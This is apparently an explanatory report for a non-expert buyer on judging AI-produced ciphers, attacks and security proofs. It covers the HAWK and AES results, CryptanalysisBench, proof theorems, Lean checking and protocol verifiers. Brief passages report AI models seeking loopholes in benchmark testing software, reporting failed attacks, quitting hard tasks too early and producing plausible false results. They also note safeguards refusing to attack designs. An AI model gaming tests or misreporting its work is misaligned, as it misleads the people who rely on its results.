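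HAWK had also shown more signs of weakness before July than its survival through two rounds suggests. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thought that only one modest step had been missing, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. A newsletter from the security vendor Qtonic Quantum mentions a draft, dated eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, of a weaker attack that another researcher produced with GPT-5.6. In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026) refuted a different security claim in the specification. A cryptographer who followed the field could have told a buyer that attackers were closing in, which the buyer could not have learned from the list of surviving candidates.

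### An attack anyone can run, and one nobody can

Straznickas and Weis ran their attack on two HAWK-256 keys, and every attempt succeeded. Each attempt took a few hours on one server with 96 processor cores. They also released the program, which finishes by signing a message with the recovered key and checking the signature with HAWK's own reference software. The clinic manager could therefore check the attack without following the mathematics, by hiring someone to generate a fresh key, run the program and see whether the forged signature passes.

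Anthropic's other July result was an attack on AES cut from ten rounds to seven. The previous best attack prepared an enormous table and looked up candidates in it, repeating each lookup for all 256 possible values of one unknown byte. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same whatever that byte is, so one lookup replaces 256. Calculating the fingerprint takes extra computation, but with several other optimizations the new attack is an estimated 200 to 800 times faster.

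The attack is still far from practical, and it does not work on full AES. The attacker must get the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ blocks that the attacker chooses, all under one key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that just sending that much data at a terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years.

Nobody can run the full attack in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, so Nasr and Carlini checked it in pieces. They used the proof checker Lean on part of the argument. They ran the complete attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, and they timed the two operations that the full attack would repeat most. In a test on full-size seven-round AES, they recovered all 50 planted keys, but they had to supply the two things that would be infeasible to find.

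Mythos Preview developed the attack in about a week. Nasr and Carlini, who have long records in computer security but are not cryptographers, needed several hundred hours over nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Anthropic's follow-up work shows the same difference. The model broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had not finished studying that attack but already trusted it more than the AES one, because a researcher could choose a random key and watch the program recover it.

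The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) calls verifiability the new bottleneck. Its author asked advanced models research questions and found that they produce real results but are much better at producing results that only look real.

A requester who asks an AI to attack a design should therefore ask for a program that finds a key, and have someone else choose the key. If the program finds it, the requester can reject the design without knowing any cryptography. The AI may instead argue that the cipher has 100 bits of strength rather than the advertised 128, which could take an expert weeks to check. For the clinic's new cipher, that check is hardly worth paying for, since an unresolved doubt is reason enough to use AES. If an AI makes a similar argument against AES itself, the manager should not start looking for a replacement, because an AI can now easily produce plausible false alarms.

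### Five models on 191 designs

CryptanalysisBench provides broader evidence than two successes that Anthropic chose to publish. In each task, the model receives a scheme's source code and a goal, such as recovering a key or forging a message. A separate machine holds the secrets and responds only to queries that the rules allow. The model must submit a program that succeeds again on new secrets without the model's help.

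The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second has 142 schemes for which Dunkelman and colleagues found no published attack fast enough to run within the limits. They tested these at full strength and, where they could, in three weakened versions. A third group, the challenge set, has shortened versions of working ciphers, including seven-round AES. The best published attacks on these versions are too slow to run. The table shows the percentage of schemes that each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

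| Schemes attacked | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Tier 2, easy version | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Tier 2, medium version | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Tier 2, hard version | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

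The last row is less alarming than it looks, because ten of the 14 full-strength schemes the models broke between them were broken through bugs in the designers' sample program that a correct program would not have. Two more were broken through gaps in the written specification. Some of the successful attacks on weakened versions also relied on flaws that the weakening had accidentally introduced. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the five models tested, had helped plan the weakening.

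The other two full-strength breaks exploited design flaws that apparently nobody had reported before. SpoC, an entry in the competition for small chips, skips a scrambling step when a message is empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each independently found this flaw and recovered the 128-bit key with two queries. Mythos 5 also broke KINDI, a method for agreeing on keys, by exploiting a mistake in its published security proof. NIST had eliminated both schemes years earlier, so nobody was relying on them.

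Bugs in the program matter to the clinic as much as discoveries about the cipher. An AI that fails to break the cipher may still find that the program skips part of a message or accepts a forged one, and the supplier can fix these bugs without changing the design.

### Attackers from outside the field

In *AI grinding*, Olejnik describes breaking published schemes without a doctorate in cryptography or mathematics. The encryption scheme that failed on the first day hides its secret behind random noise. Olejnik asked what happened to the noise as it passed through one of the scheme's encodings. It vanished for a whole family of permitted settings, and in the usual case anyone could then calculate the secret key from the public key.

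Other published designs failed in equally basic ways. An electronic voting protocol was supposed to let a voter under pressure show a fake receipt, but the fakes had a statistical pattern that showed they were fake. In another scheme, a user committed to a hidden message and revealed it later. The equation used to check the revealed message allowed a multiplier of zero, which reduced it to 0 = 0, so the user could claim to have committed to any message.

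These cases show that a scheme can be published with a flaw that one outsider and an AI can find in an afternoon. But Olejnik has a doctorate in computer science and worked on some of the results with Bartosz Naskręcki, who knows more algebra. The method is to have the AI generate many ideas for attacks and trust none of them. Most turn out to be wrong, and Olejnik says discarding those is the hard part. The clinic manager could generate just as many ideas but would struggle to tell which to discard.

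*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite errors that AI attackers make. In "authority hallucination", the model abandons a line of attack because earlier papers call it blocked, when perhaps only one version of it is, which makes a weak design look strong. In "reasoning hallucination", the model presents an attack with a subtle error, such as miscounting how many values it is free to choose, which makes a strong design look weak.

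Their method, "wishful cryptanalysis", addresses the two problems separately. Some agents must assume that the cipher can be broken and keep searching for a way to do it, while others act as referees and try to refute whatever the first group finds. The agents start with versions of the cipher small enough to break in practice, so that a short program can confirm each result before they try harder versions.

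Liu and colleagues report thirteen results that cost under $1,000 in model use, not counting the computing time to run the attacks. One solved a public challenge, open for fifteen years, to find two different messages with the same fingerprint under a six-round version of Keccak, the hash function behind the SHA-3 standard. A computer can check the pair in milliseconds. SHA-3 itself uses 24 rounds, so it remains secure.

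### What a failed attack is worth

Suppose an AI tries to break the clinic's cipher and reports that it could not. As with a human cryptographer, that failure is stronger evidence that the cipher is strong if the attacker usually breaks weak designs, and the benchmark roughly measures how often each model does. Mythos 5 missed 7 of the 49 breakable schemes in the first tier, so its failure multiplies the odds that the cipher is strong by seven. GLM-5.2 missed 17, so its failure multiplies them by about three. If half of all such ciphers were weak, a cipher that Mythos 5 failed to break would still have a one-in-eight chance of being weak, and one that GLM-5.2 failed to break would have about a one-in-four chance. All five models missed the same three schemes, so even if all five failed, the chance would be about one in seventeen.

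These figures probably overstate how well the models would do against the clinic's cipher. Every scheme in the first tier has a published attack, which the models may have seen in training, and the clinic's cipher has none. Even with an attack on SIKE published four years earlier, it was one of the three schemes that no model broke, because none of them turned that attack into a working program in the time allowed.

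Results also vary from one attempt to the next. AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, was a good test because the attack on it appeared only in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoff. Dunkelman and colleagues varied how much data the attacker could collect. Mythos 5 broke AIMer with 150 samples and with 25, but failed with unlimited samples, which should have been easier.

The AI may also have barely tried. In its first runs on shortened versions of AES, Mythos Preview reported that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher told it that models give up because they think the task is impossible, and later, in several short messages, refused easier targets and insisted on research worth publishing. Three days after the switch to seven rounds, the model had the central idea for an improved attack. If the researcher had accepted the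 first answer, the recorded result would have been that a leading model examined shortened AES and found no improvement. A new cipher doesn't have AES's reputation, but its confident description and security proof might discourage a model in the same way.

When the full-strength schemes in the benchmark looked secure, most of the models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the testing software. GPT-5.5 sent it hundreds of scripted sessions. Opus 4.8 more often tested a real attack and then reported that it had failed. In other failed runs, the model correctly identified the weakness but ran out of time before it had a working program. A requester should keep the full log, because a cryptographer may find a serious warning in an attempt that was scored as a failure.

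Some models have safeguards that block attempts to attack a design. Dunkelman and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 for this reason, and they had access to Mythos 5 only through their collaborators at Anthropic. A manager using an ordinary subscription may get a refusal, or a polite, general review that is easy to mistake for an attack.

How much a failed attack tells the requester also depends on the budget. The HAWK and AES attacks cost about $100,000 each, though Liu and colleagues show that some useful results cost far less. If the manager pastes the cipher into a chatbot and it finds no attack in two minutes, that is much weaker evidence that the cipher is secure than a failed attempt on any of those budgets. A report that an AI found no attack should include which model was used, how long it ran, what it cost and which attacks it actually carried out. The requester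 can insist on these details but needs a cryptographer to judge whether the AI tried the right attacks.

### When the standard has the flaw

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

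The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are keeping their methods secret. Chowdhary (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say AI-discovered cryptography flaws pose no immediate threat*, notes that outsiders therefore cannot judge how severe the weaknesses are. The companies and the government want everyone to move quickly to NIST's post-quantum standards, which the statement says are unaffected. Those standards replace public-key methods, which TLS uses to agree on a key and confirm who is at the other end. They do not replace AES, which then encrypts the data. This advice suggests that the weaknesses are probably in public-key methods, although the statement does not explicitly say that AES is unaffected.

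That would fit what Cryptography Engineering expected in July. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy, which gives an attacker little structure to exploit. Public-key methods need a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the key. Cryptographers know only a handful of suitable problems, and few people have studied them deeply.

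The clinic should still use AES and TLS, but it now has to follow the current version of the standards. The manager can ask the supplier whether the connection between the two sites uses post-quantum key agreement. Patient notes stay sensitive for decades, and someone could record today's traffic and decrypt it once an attack becomes available. Many browsers and servers already support post-quantum key agreement, and they usually run it alongside the older method so that an attacker has to break both. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

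Years of expert review missed these flaws, but that is not a reason to prefer the clinic's private cipher, which neither experts nor the unreleased models have examined.

The disclosures weaken the argument that a standard must be sound because nobody has published an attack on it. Birch wrote in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (October 2026) that anyone who could break important cryptography would have good reason to stay quiet. The British stayed quiet in 1917 by disguising how they had read the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German offer of alliance to Mexico. Birch also wrote that nothing in widespread use had been broken, but within six weeks the public learned of weaknesses that a few researchers and officials had known about for some time.

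Before buying, the manager should also ask how quickly the supplier could replace the cryptography in its product. Operators of smart electricity grids had to wait for their suppliers even after the replacement for their broken protocol was ready.

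## Reading a security proof

Trying attacks on a design tests it only against attacks somebody has thought of. The AI also gave the clinic manager a security proof, which is supposed to cover every attack of a stated kind, including unknown ones. In *SoK*, a survey of software for checking cryptographic work, Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues call mathematical argument perhaps the only convincing way to rule out whole classes of attack. They also describe the usual practice of writing these arguments by hand as "alarmingly fragile".

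The manager cannot follow the argument. But the theorem, the statement the argument is meant to prove, is usually only a few lines long, and a layperson can learn to read most of it.

### The game, the reduction and the bound

A proof needs an exact definition of a successful attack. Cryptographers write one as a game between an attacker and the system. A common game for encryption goes like this:

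1. The system picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker has the system encrypt any notes the attacker likes, and sees the results.
3. The attacker submits two notes of equal length, such as "test positive" and "test negative".
4. The system tosses a coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it and returns the result.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which note it was.

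Someone who guesses blindly is right half the time. The attacker's advantage is the amount by which the attacker beats that:

advantage = Pr(the attacker is right) − 1/2

It runs from 0 for an attacker who guesses at random to 1/2 for one who is always right. If no attacker can tell even these two notes apart, the encrypted version reveals nothing useful about a note except its length.

The attacker can easily win this game if the clinic's program turns the same note into the same scrambled text every time. The attacker asks for an encryption of "test positive" in step 2 and compares it with what comes back in step 4. The manager can check for this fault by encrypting one note twice under the same key. If the outputs match, the encryption fails the game regardless of the proof, but different outputs are only weak evidence that it is secure.

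Letting the attacker choose notes is realistic, because real attackers have done it. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. They had the base there send an unencrypted report that its water plant had broken, and soon decrypted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

Next, the proof assumes that some problem is hard. One such problem involves a sealed box that holds either AES with a random key or a random shuffle of all possible blocks of data. Someone may feed in blocks and look at what comes out, and must then say which is inside. Cryptographers believe that nobody can do this much better than by guessing. Proofs for public-key methods rest on other problems, such as finding the factors of a very large number.

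The reduction turns any successful attacker into a solver of the hard problem. The solver builds the clinic's encryption around the sealed box and lets the attacker play the game against it. If the box holds a random shuffle, the scrambled notes carry almost no information, so the attacker is right about half the time. If the attacker does much better, the box probably holds AES, so anyone who could win the game could also recognize AES.

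Longer proofs work in stages. Barbosa and colleagues describe changing the game slightly at each step until the attacker's chance of winning is easy to calculate, then adding up how much each change could have affected that chance. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) calls such proofs "notoriously error-prone" when people write them by hand.

At the end comes a bound, a numerical limit on the attacker's advantage. For many ways of using a cipher it looks roughly like this:

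attacker's advantage ≤ solver's advantage + q²/2ⁿ⁺¹

Here n is the number of bits in one block and q is the number of blocks encrypted under one key. The last term accounts for chance matches. Two blocks of truly random output sometimes match, but a shuffle never sends two different blocks to the same place, so an attacker who collects enough output can notice the difference. Among q blocks there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ, which gives q²/2ⁿ⁺¹.

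Suppose the clinic encrypts 2³² blocks, so q² is 2⁶⁴. With 64-bit blocks, the term is 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁵, or one half. With 128-bit blocks, it is 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁹, or about one in 37 quintillion.

| Blocks under one key | Amount of data (64-bit or 128-bit blocks) | Term for 64-bit blocks | Term for 128-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 8 or 17 megabytes | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻⁸⁹ |
| 2³² | 34 or 69 gigabytes | 1/2 | 2⁻⁶⁵ |
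| 2⁴⁸ | 2.3 or 4.5 petabytes | More than 1 | 2⁻³³ |

An advantage of one half is the most any attacker can have, so for 64-bit blocks the theorem no longer rules anything out. The proof is valid for both block sizes, and for 128-bit blocks the theorem gives excellent protection. If the clinic encrypted a gigabyte of scans a day with a 64-bit block cipher and never changed the key, the guarantee would be gone in five weeks. Attackers can exploit this in practice. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent recovered a login cookie from a web connection protected by triple-DES, which has 64-bit blocks, after recording several hundred gigabytes of traffic.

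Nobody can calculate the other term, the solver's advantage, so cryptographers estimate it from the best known attacks. An attacker who can try 2⁸⁰ keys has one chance in 2⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion, of finding a particular 128-bit AES key, and no known method does much better. There are no attacks on the AI's new cipher to estimate from. If the proof works for any cipher with AES's block size, the manager can use AES instead, and the same theorem becomes much more informative because this term can be estimated.

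Some reductions are also what cryptographers call loose, meaning that they prove a weaker security bound than the one assumed for the underlying problem. For example, if the bound multiplies the solver's advantage by q, and q is 2³², an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁸ becomes 2⁻¹⁶. That is one in 65,536, which is not reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly.

### Which attacker the proof covers

The game above defines secrecy under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA). The attacker chooses notes and sees them encrypted, but never sees how the system handles a scrambled message that the attacker has made or altered. In a chosen-ciphertext attack (IND-CCA), the attacker may also submit any scrambled message except the one from step 4 and see it decrypted.

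A design can be secure in the first game and still fail the second. Counter mode, a standard way of using AES, produces a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the note bit by bit, so flipping a bit of the scrambled message flips the same bit of the note. In the usual computer code for text, the characters "1" and "9" differ by a single bit, so someone on the network who knows where the dose appears can change 10 mg to 90 mg without learning the key.

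In the second game, the attacker flips one bit of the message from step 4, asks for the altered message to be decrypted, and flips the bit back in the result. This gives the attacker an advantage of one half with a single request. But counter mode does have a valid proof of secrecy under chosen-plaintext attack, so an AI that gave the clinic that proof could truthfully call the encryption provably secure.

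A clinic's computers react to messages from strangers, even though no clinic would decrypt messages for them. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could use a web server's error messages to decrypt a recorded session, by sending about a million altered messages and noting which ones the server accepted as properly formatted.

Experts have also confused the two properties. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing a message for public-key encryption, with a proof that covered attackers who submit messages for decryption only before they see the target. Cryptographers widely believed the proof also covered attackers who continue afterwards, and standards bodies adopted OAEP on that understanding. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof did not cover them. Other cryptographers soon proved the stronger property for OAEP combined with RSA,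 the form most people used, so nobody had to replace it. The clinic would be relying on similar luck if it accepted a proof of the weaker property and hoped for the stronger one.

A requester should look for "chosen-ciphertext" or "authenticated encryption" in the theorem itself. Authenticated encryption also requires that an attacker cannot forge a message the receiver will accept.

### OCB2

OCB2 is an authenticated encryption method that uses a block cipher such as AES. Rogaway presented it with a proof of security at a leading conference in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) broke OCB2 in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, where they wrote that it had been studied extensively and was widely believed to be secure because of its proofs.

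Inoue and Minematsu's attack on OCB2 needed the encryption of one message whose contents the attacker almost entirely knew. The attacker could then forge a message that the receiver would accept as genuine, and with more requests could forge nearly any message. Inoue and Minematsu confirmed that the attack worked on OCB2's reference program. Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer who was not involved in the work, called the story "terrifying" on 1 November.

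At that point the secrecy of messages still seemed intact. Bertram Poettering then found a way to win the guessing game, and by the middle of the month Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, showed how to read messages. Both attacks need an active attacker, one who submits altered messages for decryption. An attacker who can only choose messages and see them encrypted cannot use either attack.

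The proof misapplied another theorem. OCB2 combines each block with a secret mask that depends on the block's position. It applies the mask before and after encryption for ordinary blocks, but only before encryption for the last block, which may be incomplete. A theorem about this building block, called XEX*, establishes that both treatments are safe provided that no mask is used for both.

OCB2 follows that rule when encrypting a single message. But an attacker who changes the length of a message can turn a block that was ordinary for the sender into the last block for the receiver. The same mask then gets both treatments. The proof relied on the XEX* theorem but did not establish that the theorem's condition still held when an attacker interfered. Nobody publicly reported this gap for fourteen years.

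*Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, the combined report by Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), found that the older OCB1 and the newer OCB3 are unaffected. Those versions use a separate mask for a last block that needs special treatment, so the two treatments never share a mask. Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years. Inoue and colleagues also proposed repairs to OCB2 and proved them secure, and they understood that ISO was removing the original OCB2 from its standards.

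None of these problems came from a flaw in AES. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), by Naskrecki, the mathematician who worked with Olejnik, describes AI-assisted attacks on published schemes with a similar result. Eight constructions failed, each one level above the assumption that supported it, and none of the failures came from the underlying hard problems. One recurring cause was an argument that used different probabilities from those in the scheme it was meant to describe.

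### The quarrel over "provable security"

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes objected to the phrase "provable security" long before OCB2 was broken. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) and a long series of later papers, they argued that "proof" suggests a certainty nobody has, because the result depends on an unproven assumption and a particular model of the attacker. They preferred the term "reductionist security argument".

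Their more specific complaints were about how cryptographers used proofs. The error in OAEP had gone unnoticed for seven years, which made them doubt that anyone was reading carefully. They also calculated numerical values for bounds that designers had left as symbols. For one respected random number generator, with the settings then recommended, the theorem guaranteed security only against attackers with less time than a computer needs for a single operation.

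They also feared that a proof could make a design worse. HMQV, a 2005 method for agreeing on keys, dropped its predecessor's check on incoming keys because the proof seemed to hold without it. Menezes found attacks that the check would have stopped.

Many cryptographers were angry. Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes were blaming a method for mistakes in particular papers and for readers' misunderstandings of the theorems. After Koblitz took the argument to a wider mathematical audience in 2007, Jonathan Katz and others defended proofs as a great improvement on designing by guesswork and waiting for someone to break the result. That same year, Ivan Damgård argued more mildly that theorists and practitioners both often misread what a proof implies about a real system.

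The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Goldreich did not claim that proofs are unconditional, and people can find a gap in a proof only if someone has written it down. Barbosa and colleagues favor proofs but accept two of the main complaints about them: that errors can go unnoticed for years, and that attacks often fall outside the model even when the proof is correct. An attack of this second kind was later found on the Wi-Fi handshake, which had been proven secure. They propose checking proofs with software and making the models more realistic.

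The critics' point about language is the most useful one for the clinic manager. A specialist who reads "provably secure" looks for the assumption and the attacker model, while a buyer is more likely to stop reading.

### Proofs that AI writes and audits

The cryptographer Shai Halevi observed about twenty years ago that people in his field produce more proofs than they carefully verify. AI has made proofs much easier to produce.

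*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 30 proof problems from university cryptography courses. A professor had written the problems, and none had appeared online. Each was worth five points, and a model's score was its best total from three runs. Two other AI models graded the answers, using a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. On 306 answers that human experts also graded, the AI and human marks had a correlation of about 0.90.

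The best models came close to the human experts on these problems. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. But a professor who sets an exam question knows that the statement to be proved is true. When the clinic's manager asks for a proof that a new protocol is secure, the protocol may not be secure, and then the only right answer is a refusal or an attack. The graders also had a correct solution to compare against, which nobody has for a new design.

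One way to avoid relying on the grader is to use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. EasyCrypt is a proof assistant built for cryptographic games, and experts have found it slow to use. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-checked proofs for recent post-quantum standards took more than ten experts a year or two.

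In ShannonProver, a cryptographer writes the specification, which consists of the scheme, the definition of security and the assumptions. One group of AI agents breaks the main theorem into smaller statements, and another group tries to prove them. If the second group can't prove one, the first group splits it or reorganizes the plan. EasyCrypt checks each step, so an agent that makes a mistake can waste time but cannot get a false step accepted.

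Given the specification and the main theorem, the system completed a proof for MEE-CBC, an older way of protecting TLS traffic, in 2 hours. The original proof took experts a few weeks. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, which protects many web connections today, the system took about 5 hours, compared with an estimated few months for the original proof. Ma and colleagues based that estimate on comparable projects because no record of the original effort survives.

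These are large reductions in the most tedious part of the work, but the designs were well known, and experts had already described them and proved them secure. The clinic's AI also chose the design, wrote the specification and stated the theorem. With ShannonProver, a cryptographer makes those decisions, and EasyCrypt does not check whether they are right.

Other researchers use AI to look for mistakes in proofs that people wrote in ordinary prose. The main difficulty, according to Mai, Tang and colleagues' *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (2026), is that somebody has to judge whether a supposed flaw is real. An agent that looks for bugs in a program can run it and see whether it crashes, but a faulty proof gives no such visible sign.

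Their system, A0, writes that judgment down in three documents, which they call books. An audit playbook guides the search for flaws, an answerbook lists the known flaws in each test case, and a grading playbook sets out how much credit a reported flaw deserves. When A0 reports something the books do not cover, human experts decide the case and revise the books.

The arrangement gives agents a target to learn from, set by experts who have already studied the proofs in question. No expert has studied a proof that an AI wrote for the clinic this morning. The manager can run an auditor on it, but has no expert answers to check whether the auditor found everything.

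Still, AI auditors have found real mistakes. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes how Google researchers told their Gemini model to act as a hostile reviewer. It found a bug that people had missed in a paper on SNARGs, which are very short proofs that a statement is true. The benchmark's break of KINDI also began with a mistake in a published proof. The system in *Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers* maps how each result depends on earlier ones, then looks for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Such a map might have drawn attention to the condition overlooked in OCB2's proof.

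A report is most useful to a requester when it identifies a particular step and the reason it fails, because an expert can look at that step first. A report of "no errors found" deserves the same caution as a failed attempt to break the design.

### "Checked in Lean"

The AI may instead hand over a proof and say that Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant, has checked it. A successful check is strong evidence that the argument is valid, but not that it proves what the buyer wants.

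Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, begins with a two-line example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that for any whole number n of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The post's Lean version looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly formed statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

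A statement that is true but too weak would be worse for the clinic, because Lean would accept its proof. An AI could prove secrecy against an attacker who cannot alter messages, and Lean would not detect that real attackers can.

The slip can also be hidden in a definition. *ProofVMM* (2026), a method for auditing Lean proofs, warns that Lean assigns default values to expressions that are normally undefined, so dividing by zero gives zero. Suppose a specification defines the attacker's success rate as the number of keys for which the attack works divided by the total number of keys, and an error leaves the set of keys empty. The success rate is then 0/0, which Lean treats as 0, so the design counts as "secure" against every attacker.

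Sometimes the checked theorem is different from the main result. OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October included 290 with Lean code, and Xena notes that for about 38 of these the code does not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did. One of the papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. *ProofVMM* describes a submission in which the target remained unproved and none of the 21 checked theorems contributed to it. A buyer therefore learns very little from the number of verified theorems a supplier advertises.

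An expert can often compare the Lean statement with the claim in minutes, but it sometimes takes longer because the expert must also read every definition the statement uses, and the definitions those depend on. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write about 6.5 million lines of proof for the messaging program Signal, which rest on about 26,000 lines that a person must trust. This leaves a specialist far less to check, but it doesn't help the clinic manager. A proof can also rest on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list them, and an expert should check that the claim in dispute isn't among them.

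The checker can also be wrong, though this is now the smallest of these worries. AI agents found faults in the part of Lean that checks proofs, and its developers described two rounds of repairs in August. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers written separately from the official one. One has a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory contains none. A single command checks a proof with all of them in an isolated environment.

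The clinic's IT contractor could run that command without knowing any cryptography, and should do so before anyone relies on the word "checked". Isolation matters because AI-written code could delete files while it runs. Checking a large proof may also require a more powerful computer. Xena describes running out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

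### The clinic's proof, line by line

The manager can ask the AI to restate its theorem by filling in the blanks in this sentence: "If [problem] is hard, then an attacker with [powers], [amount of time] and [amount of data] has at most [advantage] in [game]." The completed sentence should match the theorem in the proof, and the manager can check some of it without help.

| Part of the theorem | What the manager can check | What needs an expert |
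|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Does it have a name, and does the name appear in published standards? Or does it only say that the AI's own cipher is strong? | Whether the problem is really hard with these settings |
| Property | Does it say chosen-plaintext, chosen-ciphertext or authenticated encryption? | Whether the formal game matches that name and the clinic's needs |
| Attacker | Can the attacker alter, repeat and delay messages? | Whether the model leaves out something that real attackers can do |
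| Bound | What number comes out for the clinic's daily traffic, times the days that one key stays in use? | Whether the formula is right and what to enter for the hard problem |
| Argument | Has somebody other than the AI run a proof checker on it? | Whether every step holds, if no checker has confirmed it, and whether the checked statement is the one in the sentence |

A blank the AI cannot fill, a bound near one half, and an assumption that mentions only the new cipher are all reasons to stop. Good answers in the middle column are weaker evidence, because a language model can produce the right names for a theorem it has not proved.

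An expert should read the theorem and its definitions before the argument. If the theorem is about the wrong property, the clinic does not need to pay anyone to check the rest of the proof.

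## Running a protocol verification tool

The clinic's protocol is only a few messages long, but an attacker can start several copies of it at once, carry messages from one copy to another and pose as a different person in each. Someone checking a proof by hand can easily overlook one of these combinations. Protocol verification tools search through them automatically.

The user gives the tool a list of goals and a model that describes the messages, the participants and the attacker in the tool's own language. The tool then searches for a proof that no attacker in the model can defeat the goals, or for an attack that defeats them. *Formal verification*, a guide to these tools by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends them for every new protocol. It defines a new protocol as any combination of ciphers, signatures or hash functions that no standard specifies and no published paper has analyzed.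 By that definition, the clinic's protocol is new even if its AI used only AES.

### Messages as symbols

The most automated tools work in the symbolic model, which ignores bits. A message is a term, an expression such as E(k, m) for the note m encrypted under the key k. The only facts about encryption are the equations that the user writes down, usually just this one:

D(k, E(k, m)) = m

The manager's tests confirmed this equation. In the symbolic model, it also describes the only way to get anything out of E(k, m). Someone without k learns nothing about m and cannot alter it. Dax (2025), in *Advancing Security Protocol Verification*, calls this the perfect cryptography assumption.

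The attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, delay and resend every message. The attacker can also build new messages from known pieces. An attacker who has E(k, m), E(j, k) and j can work out k, and then m. Cryptographers call an attacker with these powers a Dolev–Yao attacker, after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who described it in the early 1980s.

Symbolic tools are good at finding logical mistakes, such as the missing mark that let someone resend Monday's instruction to double a dose. They cannot find weaknesses in a cipher, so their result is the same whether the clinic uses AES, TEA1 (the radio cipher with 32 bits of real strength) or the AI's untested cipher. If the user models counter mode as ordinary encryption, the tool will also miss the attack that changes 10 mg to 90 mg, because no equation in the model lets the attacker flip a bit of the ciphertext.

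### How the tools search

ProVerif turns the protocol and the attacker into if-then rules. For example, if the attacker can send B a request, the attacker obtains B's reply. ProVerif combines the rules to see whether they lead to "the attacker knows the secret". *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017), a tutorial, warns that this process may never end. The rules also do not record how many times a step has happened, so ProVerif sometimes finds a chain of rules that no real run could follow. In that case it reports that it cannot prove the security goal.

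Tamarin checks a security goal by assuming it has failed and working backward. If the goal is that the attacker never learns a key, Tamarin lists every step that could have revealed the key, then everything that must have happened before each of those steps. If every path ends in a contradiction, the goal holds. If a path leads back to a complete run of the protocol, that run is an attack. When the automatic search does not reach a result, an expert can guide it by hand. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to guide the search.

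| Answer | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No attacker in the model can defeat this goal | Whether the model and the goal are the right ones |
| Attack found | One run of the model defeats the goal | Whether the real protocol allows that run, or the model contains a mistake |
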